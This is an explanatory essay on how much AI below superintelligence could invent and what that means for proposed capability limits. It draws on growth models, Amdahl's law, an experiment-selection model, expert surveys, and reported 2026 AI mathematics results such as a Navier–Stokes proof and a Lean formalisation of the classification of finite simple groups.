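# What AI short of superintelligence could invent, and what that means for proposals to limit AI

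## What counts as AI short of superintelligence, and why the question is asked

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it as of December 2026. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid it, temporarily or permanently, while less capable AI stays in use. *AI 2040*, a plan from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, would delay it until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, July 2026). A rule that forbids building AI above some level of ability is called a capability limit. If governments adopted one, what would people still get from AI, and which dangers would remain?

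*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes current models as superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough, with clear weaknesses in continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. The recent results it lists include a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks, and nearly a thousand security flaws that AI found in the core of the Linux operating system.

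### Four levels of ability

In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, Aguirre (2025) describes AI systems by three properties: autonomy (how far a system acts without direction), generality (how wide a range of tasks it can take on) and intelligence (how well it does them). Tool AI does not combine all three at a high level. It is either narrow, or general but not autonomous, and people direct its use. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is a tool even though it outperforms every human at that task. A chatbot that can discuss anything but acts only when asked is also a tool. It may stop being one once its users let it plan and act for days unattended, so the category depends on how people deploy a system as well as on how capable it is.

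Human-level AI is about as capable as the median person at most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). They expect the first such system to be already superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches the median at most of the others. Aguirre uses "AGI" for something much stronger, a fully autonomous system that matches or exceeds *top* human capability. A ban on "AGI" would therefore apply at very different levels of capability depending on whose definition the drafters used.

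The AI Futures Project has largely given up the term for that reason. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which forecasts when AI will reach various milestones, uses "top-human-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In a thought experiment that accompanies the definition, the system arrives in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and has three months to prepare. It qualifies as TED-AI if it could then fully automate 95% of the jobs that Americans do remotely. It doesn't have to do them all at once, since there might not be enough chips, but it must be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power.

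The AI Futures Project sets a higher bar for superintelligence. The gap between the system and the best humans must be twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional, with both gaps expressed in standard deviations. The AI's position is the percentile at which it would fall among an unlimited number of people drawn from the population in question, converted into standard deviations above the median. If the best human is four standard deviations above the median, which is about one person in 30,000, a superintelligence has to be twelve above, a level that fewer than one person in 10<sup>32</sup> would reach. No inspector could measure such a percentile, so although the definition makes the concept precise, anyone who wanted to enforce a limit would need some other test.

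Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence by comparison with organisations rather than individuals. The AI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in a tenth of the time or less. A TED-AI falls short of this standard. But Genewein and colleagues also say that a system at expert level across a broad set of tasks, and no higher, would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their two definitions. The AI Futures Project's plan would pause at TED-AI, so on one reading the plan permits a kind of superintelligence.

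### Speed, numbers and quality

The upper boundary is also hard to draw because superintelligence could take different forms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three in an influential 2014 book. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, summarises them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and adding more of them or organising them better improves it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

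Each form suits different work. In the guide's example, someone who worked at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching side by side would find it only a little faster than one. Many minds help when a job splits into parts, such as checking a thousand documents, but they have to spend time communicating with each other, which a single fast mind does not. Bostrom calls what a system can do by itself its direct reach. He argued that the three forms have the same indirect reach, because any one of them could eventually build the others.

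A capability limit usually restricts how good a single system may be, but not how fast it runs or how many copies exist. Software can be copied perfectly, including its memories, and runs as fast as its hardware permits. Genewein and colleagues consider millions or billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, and find it hard to argue that together they would not amount to superintelligence.

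A million copies of a TED-AI, each running at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of work in a year. They would take about eleven days to match the 300,000 person-years that an organisation of 30,000 experts puts in over a decade. None of the copies would break a rule that limits the capabilities of a single system.

The number of copies that could run would also keep growing while the limit held. In their DeepMind report, Genewein and colleagues combine three trends of the past decade: computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware about 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms about threefold. Together these multiply to 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Ten more years at that rate would allow ten billion copies of a system for every one that can run today. Even if the limit also froze research on algorithms, cheaper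 chips and higher spending would still multiply computing power by about 3.75 a year, or more than 500,000-fold in a decade. Spending may well not keep growing that fast, and Genewein and colleagues also work through the case where it stalls. Improvements in hardware and algorithms alone would then cut the cost of a fixed job at least fourfold a year, so a task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

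It is less certain that a vast amount of thinking would produce a vast amount of invention. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one commenter reported counts from four lists of significant advances, which showed advances per scientist falling a thousandfold to ten-thousandfold between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists had probably risen by about as much, which would mean that the extra scientists added next to nothing. This evidence is weak because the counts came without the underlying data, and lists of great discoveries tend to include only the most prominent few from any period, however much other work was done. Another commenter, who had done experiments on graphene, blamed the slowdown on the easy experiments running out, and doubted that science would keep its present pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. This seems the better explanation, but it gives little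 support to anyone relying on large numbers of AIs, since harder problems would slow a million copies too.

Copies of an AI have some advantages over a crowd of scientists. They can share what they learn directly, and one coordinator could in principle talk to all of them at once, whereas a human organisation needs layers of managers. But much of a human group's strength comes from its members knowing different things. Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a collective of near-identical systems can gain in the same way.

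### What depends on the answer

The case for or against a limit depends on the benefits that AI below the limit could deliver, the benefits that only AI above it could deliver, and the dangers that AI below it already poses.

If AI below the limit can produce most of the medicines, energy and materials that people hope for, people would give up little by accepting a limit. But even when AI below the limit could invent a technology, AI above it might do so decades sooner, and people would go without the benefits in the meantime.

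It is harder to say what only superintelligence could deliver, partly because superintelligence would also have limits. Any experiment that computers cannot simulate well enough would still have to run at the speed of the physical world, and construction would still take time and energy. Genewein and colleagues are not certain that even a superintelligence could cure ageing, rearrange matter at will with tiny robots or upload human brains. If no AI could achieve a particular goal, forbidding superintelligence would not mean giving up that goal.

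*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) lists several dangers that could come with AI not far short of human level. Specialised systems could spread the ability to make new and deadlier biological weapons. Others could run huge swarms of autonomous drones, or disrupt politics and public knowledge, and the rising stakes could set off a major war. A capability limit that allowed such AI would remove none of these dangers. It would also hold back one possible defence, since Bostrom expects that a superintelligence that reliably pursued human aims could help counter new weapons and avoid wars.

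Aguirre holds that AI tools can give people the beneficial technologies that AI creates, without autonomous AI that matches or exceeds top human ability. By contrast, Bostrom holds that delaying superintelligence would mean more deaths, because some 170,000 people die every day and superintelligence could prevent many of these deaths.

Both claims bear on medicine, and Bostrom's own reasoning shows how much medical progress could affect the case for delay. Suppose people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years without deploying AGI. Waiting fifty years would then carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now, because five years at the present rate plus forty-five at roughly a tenth of it equal about nine and a half years at the present rate. Bostrom says it might then make sense to wait that long while safety research continued.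 He doubts that AI near human level would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments must go through long trials and then reach patients around the world. He finds an early breakthrough more plausible if AGI is still several decades away. So someone who accepts his whole framework but is more hopeful about what lesser AI can do for medicine could still favour a long delay.

The disagreement rests on an assumption that Bostrom (2009) stated openly in *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book. He wrote that human brainpower is arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. If so, much greater intelligence should greatly speed up the invention of nearly everything. Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, written for the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, are not sure that brainpower is the main limit. They argue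 that forecasters have thought carefully about how good AI will become but hardly at all about how difficult particular technologies are to develop.

They suggest asking what a billion AIs at the TED-AI level could build. One example is molecular nanotechnology, which is manufacturing by machines that place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. If a billion of these AIs could develop it within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too, and a limit set just above TED-AI would not prevent its development. If they probably could not, the next questions are which further abilities it would require and whether any AI would have them.

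## How to estimate what a given level of AI could build

Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, expects that within a year or two of starting work, a vast population of superhuman AI agents will develop molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel near the speed of light. Denain and Ho, writing partly in response to such forecasts, find it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it does all AI research, but they are less sure that new technologies would follow as fast.

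Denain and Ho propose taking one technology at a time and defining it concretely. A self-replicating interstellar probe, for instance, is a machine that can land in a new star system, build copies of itself from local materials and launch them onward at a large fraction of the speed of light. The next step is to state what the available AI can do, what hardware it needs, how many copies there are, how fast they run and what access they have to robots. For example, each copy might be able to replace any remote worker and need one high-end chip to run. The last step is to estimate how long that AI would take, or what resources it would need. Repeating the estimate with different assumptions about AI shows how much the answer depends on them. Denain and Ho know of only one public analysis of this kind, Damon Binder's study of solar power in an economy with abundant robot labour.

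This procedure suits the question of a capability limit better than forecasting AI's effect on total output, which economists do more often. Knowing that the world economy would grow a hundredfold would not be enough to work out whether people could upload their brains or whether an AI could make a new biological weapon. An analyst could use the procedure to estimate when a technology would arrive with TED-AI, and again with something smarter. The gap between the two dates would be how long the limit would delay the technology.

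### Exploratory engineering and its record

The estimate itself relies on exploratory engineering, which means working out from known science whether people could build a technology that does not yet exist, and by what steps. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky did this for rockets in 1903, 41 years before one reached space. He derived an equation for the speed that a rocket can gain, Δv, from the speed of its exhaust, v, its mass with fuel, m<sub>0</sub>, and its mass without, m<sub>1</sub>:

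Δv = v × ln(m<sub>0</sub>/m<sub>1</sub>)

A rocket has to gain about 11.2 km/s to escape the Earth's gravity. Hydrogen burning in oxygen produces an exhaust speed of around 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must weigh about 13 times as much full as empty, which is difficult but not hopeless. With an exhaust speed of 1 km/s, a generous figure for gunpowder, the ratio would be more than 70,000. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuels could power a rocket to escape speed but gunpowder could not.

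The writer Arthur C. Clarke worked out that three communications satellites, at fixed points above the equator, could relay radio, television and telephone calls to nearly the whole world. He did so about 19 years before the first such satellite launched.

Denain and Ho admit that they picked these two cases to support their argument, and that the record might look much worse if someone could list the failures too. The cases show that the method can work, but not how often. Both also involve machines whose behaviour follows from a few well-understood equations. Nobody can calculate a new drug's effects on the human body this way, so a drug designed on paper deserves less trust than a rocket designed on paper.

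*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) is a more ambitious example. It examines how hard it would be to send probes to every galaxy that a spacecraft can still reach. If humans could do this fairly easily, then civilisations in millions of other galaxies could have reached the Milky Way by now, which makes the absence of aliens harder to explain. The analysis assumes that people will eventually be able to do whatever nature does, and that they can automate any task they can perform. Together these assumptions allow for AI, self-copying machines, and projects on any scale, given enough time and energy.

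Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that builds more machines when it arrives. Armstrong and Sandberg take as an upper bound a detailed and very cautious design that an engineer published in 1980, which weighed 500 tons. At the other extreme, they cite the acorn, which weighs about a gram and is in effect a solar-powered machine that builds a large factory for making more acorns. They settle on 30 grams for the replicator.

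The energy for the launch comes from a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built from material mined on Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. The panels turn a third of the sunlight into usable power, and a tenth of that power lifts material into space. Half of the material is suitable for collectors, and processing it and putting the collectors into orbit takes five years. The new collectors supply more power for mining, so the swarm grows very rapidly with each five-year cycle, and the whole planet is used up in 31 years. Launching all the probes would then take at most six hours of the swarm's output.

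The result is more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. With the 500-ton replicator, the same launch would take up to 11,400 years instead of six hours, because the payload is nearly 17 million times heavier. That delay hardly matters to an argument about aliens, who have had billions of years, but it matters a great deal for estimating what people could do this century. The time needed to dismantle Mercury depends mainly on the five-year cycle of mining, processing and transport. Halving the efficiency of the panels would add roughly five years, while doubling the processing time would add more than twenty. AI that thinks a hundred times faster than people would therefore speed up the project only if it found a way to shorten that cycle.

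Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that showing a machine is compatible with known physics is much easier than estimating when, how or whether anyone could build it. They expect AI and self-copying machines within the next few millennia. An estimate for a capability limit needs a much narrower range of dates, so it has to account for the parts of a project that thinking does not speed up.

### What faster thinking leaves untouched

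Suppose that thinking takes up a share f of a project's duration, and that AI does the thinking s times faster. Everything else takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a project would take ten years, with six spent thinking and four on experiments and construction, so f is 0.6. If AI thinks a hundred times faster, the six years shrink to 22 days, but the other four years remain, so the project goes about 2.5 times faster. If thinking makes up 95% of the work instead, nine and a half years shrink to 35 days and six months remain, so the project takes about seven months, which is 17 times faster.

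Even infinitely fast thinking would raise the 60% project's speedup only from 2.46 times to 2.5 times. If superintelligence differed from a fast TED-AI only in speed, forbidding it would delay such a project by about three weeks. The 95% project could gain a little more, with a maximum speedup of 20 times.

But the formula treats the experimental bottleneck as fixed, and a better researcher might need fewer experiments. Second Thoughts' *Intermediate Superintelligence*, a blog essay from the time of GPT-4, leaves open whether a superintelligent AI researcher would be three times or a thousand times as productive as a human one. The figure would be closer to three if progress consists mostly of small steps that each depend on information from the last, and closer to a thousand if people routinely miss breakthroughs that the existing data would already support.

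### Choosing better experiments

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a way to put numbers on this. Luuk, who works in research at the drug company Pfizer, models a researcher with a pool of untested hypotheses, a fraction r of which would lead to progress. With probability β the researcher picks the best hypothesis in the pool, and otherwise picks one at random. The chance that a test pays off is then

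π = β + (1 − β)r

A smarter researcher has a higher β, and their advantage over a less smart one is the ratio of their values of π. Luuk sets β at 0.1 for a "regular" researcher and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If 5% of the hypotheses are productive, the regular researcher succeeds in 14.5% of tests and the superintelligent one in 90.5%, so the superintelligent researcher is 6.2 times faster. If half of the hypotheses are productive, the advantage is only 1.7, because even random guesses succeed half the time. The advantage grows as productive hypotheses become rarer, but it can never exceed 0.9 divided by 0.1, or nine.

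If the four years of physical work in the ten-year project above consisted entirely of such tests, better choices would cut that work by a factor of 6.2, to about eight months. Combined with thinking that is a hundred times faster, this would speed up the project about 14 times, compared with 2.5 times from faster thinking alone.

Luuk also ran simulations in which an agent works through 100 hypotheses that might bring progress. As in real science, the agent can test some of them only after confirming others. In most scenarios, useless hypotheses outnumber these 100 by three to one or nine to one. A digital test takes one unit of time and a physical test takes 100. In two scenarios, ten of the hypotheses that most others depend on also need official approval, which makes testing them 20 times slower if the tests are digital and five times slower if they are physical. Luuk ran each of the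 six scenarios 100 times for every level of intelligence and measured how long the agent took to make all the progress available to it.

| Scenario | Regular agent (β = 0.1) | Superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Speed-up |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless hypotheses | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, many useless hypotheses | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
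| Little initial knowledge, digital tests | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| The same, with approvals | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Little initial knowledge, physical tests | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| The same, with approvals | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Intelligence helped most, in relative terms, in the physical scenario without approvals, but the superintelligent agent still needed 979 units of time there, compared with 10.5 in the digital one. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902. Luuk presents this as a dilemma for anyone who expects superintelligence to transform the physical world within days, because intelligence adds little when problems are easy, and when they are hard it adds a lot but the tests still take a long time. Approvals slowed the superintelligent agent by a factor of about five in the digital case and the regular agent by only 1.6, since the regular agent was already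 losing most of its time on useless tests. Luuk therefore prefers controls on what AI may do and know to limits on its intelligence.

### How firm the ceiling is

The ceiling of nine follows from the values Luuk chose for β. If people pick the best experiment one time in a thousand instead of one time in ten, the ceiling rises to about a thousand. If they pick it one time in three, it falls to about three. Second Thoughts left both possibilities open, and the model does not resolve which is correct. When Luuk compared the superintelligent agent with much weaker ones, the largest gains in the simulations were 55-fold and 82-fold.

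The value of β for the best human scientists matters especially for a limit set at TED-AI, because a TED-AI that only matched them would have the same β. If that value is 0.1, the entire gain from choosing better experiments, up to ninefold or tenfold, would require AI above the limit. If the best scientists already choose experiments nearly as well as possible, superintelligence would add almost nothing by choosing better ones. In the simulations, raising β from 0.9 to a perfect 1.0 saved at most about a tenth of the time.

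Luuk also assumes that a test takes equally long whoever designs it, and calls this the model's "strongest structural commitment". Luuk concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, but the simulations leave this out. Luuk replies that scientists have to develop and check a new instrument at the old speed. But they do this only once, and the instrument saves time on every later test. If a smarter agent's instruments cut each test to a tenth of its former length, the ceiling would rise from nine towards ninety.

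Each test in the model also settles a single hypothesis with a yes or a no, whereas real experiments can bear on many at once. Luuk argues that allowing for this would make little difference because the best agents already waste almost no tests, but that holds only if every hypothesis needs its own test. If one experiment could settle ten hypotheses, an agent could need fewer tests than the model's supposed minimum. And since all the agents draw on the same list of hypotheses, they end up with about the same knowledge. The model can therefore estimate how much sooner a smarter AI would reach that knowledge, but not whether it would think of something that no human-level AI ever would.

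Agents in the simulations run one test at a time. In reality, a less intelligent AI could make up for choosing worse hypotheses by running many tests at once. If 5% of hypotheses are productive, a regular agent running fifteen tests in parallel would have the same 90% chance of at least one success per round as a superintelligent agent running one, but it would have to pay for fifteen times as many tests. More laboratories could therefore partly make up for a limit on an AI's intelligence.

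Luuk answers that parallel testing often doesn't speed up experiments that take years or have to wait for earlier results. This is true, but those delays slow all AI, including superintelligence, so they are only a weak reason to expect much more from superintelligence than from a large number of TED-AIs.

### Getting more from each experiment

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think abundant AI would find many ways around the experimental bottleneck. If experiments were the scarce resource, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful ones and analysing the results. AI could direct human workers to run more experiments in parallel, and robots could later replace those workers. AI could also reanalyse old data and replace physical tests with simulations in fields such as materials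 science, robotics and parts of biology.

AlphaFold already shows how far prediction can replace measurement. It has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, and MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have taken 80 years to produce what it did in one year. Hardly any proposed limit would forbid AlphaFold, because it is a narrow tool. But it learned from structures that laboratories had measured over several decades, and few fields have comparable data. Drug developers also need more than predicted structures, and experiments still give finer detail on how a protein binds to other molecules.

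Pure reasoning sometimes gets far ahead of experiment. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012. Luuk uses this example to argue that a theory becomes knowledge only once someone has confirmed it. More AI could widen this gap. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that in multiple scientific fields, AI can propose more than scientists can feasibly test. It adds that scientists are unlikely to pay to test an AI's hypothesis without good reason to expect useful results. An AI that could reliably rank its own proposals would therefore be more useful to them than one that produced more proposals.

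### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse combine these considerations into an estimate for technology as a whole. They think it more likely than not that AI, if nobody slows it down, will compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less. Their calculation starts from a standard economic model in which the growth rate of technology depends on research effort, S, and on the level that technology has already reached, A:

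growth rate = constant × S<sup>0.75</sup> × A<sup>−2.4</sup>

The exponent 0.75 accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work, so doubling their number raises the growth rate by about 68% rather than 100%. The exponent −2.4 accounts for new ideas becoming harder to find. When technology doubles, the same amount of research produces about a fifth of the previous growth rate. The values come from economists' estimates for 1930 to 2015, when research effort grew by about 4% a year. At that pace, the model yields productivity growth of 1.25% a year. A "century" of progress is a hundred years of growth at this rate, which raises productivity about 3.5-fold.

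To fit this into ten years, productivity would have to grow ten times as fast. Research effort would first have to jump 21.5-fold to reach that speed. It would then have to grow 40% a year, or another 29-fold over the decade, to maintain that speed as ideas became harder to find. Altogether, research effort would have to rise about 600-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that. Even their conservative scenario starts with AI contributing as much research effort as all human researchers, and AI's contribution then grows fivefold a year. The largest training runs stop growing at that point, but each year algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient and the computing power available for running AI doubles. After ten years the research effort has risen ten-million-fold, which in their model is enough for more than 300 years of progress. In the aggressive scenario, where AI also speeds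 up its own improvement, the effort grows 25-fold a year.

The conservative scenario resembles a world with a capability limit in that most of the growth could come from running more copies rather than training larger systems. Even if the limit also froze progress in algorithms, computing power would still rise about 1,000-fold in a decade. That would be just enough for a century of progress if research required only thinking.

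But research also requires experiments and equipment, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose that the necessary increase in effort is ten times larger, or about 10,000-fold. The conservative scenario exceeds that by a factor of a thousand, while growth in computing power alone would fall short by a factor of ten. The tenfold allowance is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can always make up for missing experiments, which Amdahl's law suggests is wrong. If a project includes a five-year test that nothing can replace or shorten, it will take at least five years even with unlimited research effort.

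Much depends on this, as a footnote crediting the economist Phil Trammell shows. In his version, useful work for extra researchers gradually runs out, and technological growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises growth to 19.6% a year, about 13 times the 1.5% that this version takes as normal. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions. It is weaker than the 19.6% figure suggests, because growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort rises at a steady rate, growth averages about 10.6% a year, which produces about 70 years of progress in ten. Accounting for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas would lower that estimate further.

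Seventy years of progress in a decade would still transform the world. But neither figure is much use for predicting a particular technology, which needs its own estimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that progress could average a century per decade with no advance at all in medicine, if mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation moved fast enough.

### From invention to use

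A technology also has to reach people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect this to take decades, however fast AI improves. They argue that separate limits apply to how fast new AI methods are invented, how fast products that use them are developed, and how fast people and organisations change how they work.

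Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little to raise measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from electrifying their existing plants. They had to learn by trial and error how to redesign the buildings around production lines, reorganise the work, and hire and train people differently. The early figures for generative AI seem to fit this pattern. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used it, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

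Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. The program AlphaZero taught itself to play chess better than any human within hours, because it could play against itself as often as its computers allowed. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road can kill people, so developers could expand testing only gradually. Much of what organisations know is not written down, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each one. Testing drugs and economic policies involves experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will or should let AI developers rapidly increase the number of such experiments.

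This is a good argument against expecting most of the benefits of new technology within a few years, but it is less convincing for inventions that work without wide adoption. A cheaper power source helps the world only after companies have built a lot of it, while a single laboratory might be enough to make a new weapon. Slow adoption would therefore tend to delay the benefits of AI kept below a capability limit more than its dangers. It would also delay the benefits of superintelligence, so people would lose less by waiting for it. Electricity may also be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads, because AI can do some of the redesigning and retraining that factory owners had to do themselves.

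In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that debates over whether AI will transform society are at bottom philosophical disagreements about the history and future of technological change, rather than objective disagreements about the technologies. That describes this dispute quite well. MacAskill and Moorhouse extrapolate from the growth of research since 1930, while Narayanan and Kapoor extrapolate from the spread of electricity, and no experiment will soon show which precedent fits better. The description applies less well to disputes about a single technology, because anyone can check whether a proposed rocket has enough fuel or how many years of testing a plan requires.

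### What experts expect

Surveys of experts offer another kind of evidence. In June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began questioning a panel of 339 experts on AI, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize. The experts put the chance at 20% for 2030, according to Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*.

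It happened in September 2026, when OpenAI published a proof by its AI agents about the equations of fluid flow. This early success is some reason to suspect that the panel underestimated AI in mathematics, though it doesn't prove that the forecasts were bad, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. It is much weaker evidence about medicine or materials, because a computer can check a proof, while a new drug or material needs physical tests.

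The experts also differed widely, and their disagreement made up 51% of the variance in the panel's forecasts. Bazir reports that they gave a 63% chance that by 2040 AI would rank at least as the technology of the century, and a 32% chance that it would rank as the technology of the millennium.

Experts answer these questions for the world they expect, including whatever AI they think will exist by then. An expert who expects superintelligence by 2035 and one who expects only better tools might give the same probability for a discovery by 2040, yet disagree about how a capability limit would change it. A survey could distinguish these views by asking for two dates for each technology, one if AI development continues freely and one if nobody builds anything above TED-AI.

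## Mathematics and software

AI short of superintelligence has so far achieved the most in mathematics. Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof, so the experimental bottleneck hardly applies. In May 2025, a group of mathematicians was trying out AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that writes programs, scores them automatically and builds on the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solutions to 23 of their 67 problems and matched them on 36. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the group, thought an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months. By September 2026, AI had settled a question open for about 90 years.

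### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid. Engineers and scientists use them to design aircraft, forecast the weather and study blood flow. For a fluid of constant density, the main equation is

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

Here u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure (divided by density), ν its viscosity and f any outside force. A second equation, ∇ · u = 0, rules out compression. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts out smooth, with no jumps or kinks, can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Real fluids cannot reach infinite speed, so in that case the equations would no longer describe them.

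The official version of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem asks for a proof of any one of four statements. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth. In C and D, some flow breaks down under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, the fluid begins at rest, and the force creates a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a long, thin shape. The vortex speeds up without limit as it shrinks, but its energy stays finite.

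The hard part was keeping the force f smooth. One can write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and define f as whatever force balances the equation, but that force would normally become infinite too. The proof needed a flow in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit but cancel so precisely that the remaining force stays smooth.

On September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open ones. The agents used an unreleased model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best public model at the time. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages within their group. Some groups tried to prove A or B, and others tried to prove C or D.

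Nearly 100 agents also worked for about 50 hours on an easier problem, the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. They found a flow that breaks down with no outside force. OpenAI then moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. It also used Codex, its coding tool, to gather the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and to verify it.

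The 10,000 agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), or roughly 13 million each. The programmer Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million. OpenAI's executives told reporters that the solution cost "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

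The credit is in dispute. Scientific American recounts that the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had found a promising approach to the equations. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic took it up about a year before OpenAI's announcement, with help from language models. By August 15 they had proved that the Euler equations break down under an outside force. OpenAI later realised that the rumours it had heard were about this work. It acknowledges that Buckmaster and Alpöge proved that result first, and says that neither its staff nor its agents saw the work before publication. But it cannot rule out that de-identified data from the two mathematicians' use of its products helped improve its models.

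People chose the problem for the agents, and a rumour about other people's progress helped prompt the attempt, but the agents produced the proof. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Buckmaster and Alpöge released a stronger result on November 20, a breakdown with no outside force.

### Checking a 15,000-page proof

The second case mostly involves checking a proof. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing one after another always gives a transformation in the collection, which also contains the reverse of each. Finite groups break down into simple groups somewhat as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification of finite simple groups sorts them all into 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which runs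 to some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. They announced it as complete in 1983, but filling a gap in it took another 1,221 pages in 2004, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

*Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom, 2026) describes how the company Axiom Math translated the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Its staff gave dozens of AI agents a plan with 108 milestones, and the agents wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues have published the plan in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

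The translation exposed many errors in the published articles. Most were misprints, mistakes in tables or forgotten conditions, but 34 were more notable problems that Axiom had to resolve. The most substantial was in a 1986 argument for one component, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网 reports that a key claim in that argument fails for the group PSL₂(49). Axiom worked with two of the field's experts, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, on a repair that required a new theorem, based on a theory Solomon developed in 1976.

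Apart from that repair, the agents were formalising a proof that people had already found, which is easier than discovering one. But they kept to it over 15,000 pages, which experts had not expected so soon. In early September, 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that a team led from Tsinghua University had used AI to formalise four of the theorems leading to the full classification. A member of the team said that formalising the whole classification was still a very long way off, but Axiom announced less than eight weeks later that it had done so.

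### The Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below any given point can differ from a standard estimate. Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's model, proved it three months after an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed in August 2026. At the time of the failed attempt, Anthropic announced progress on a related problem, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago".

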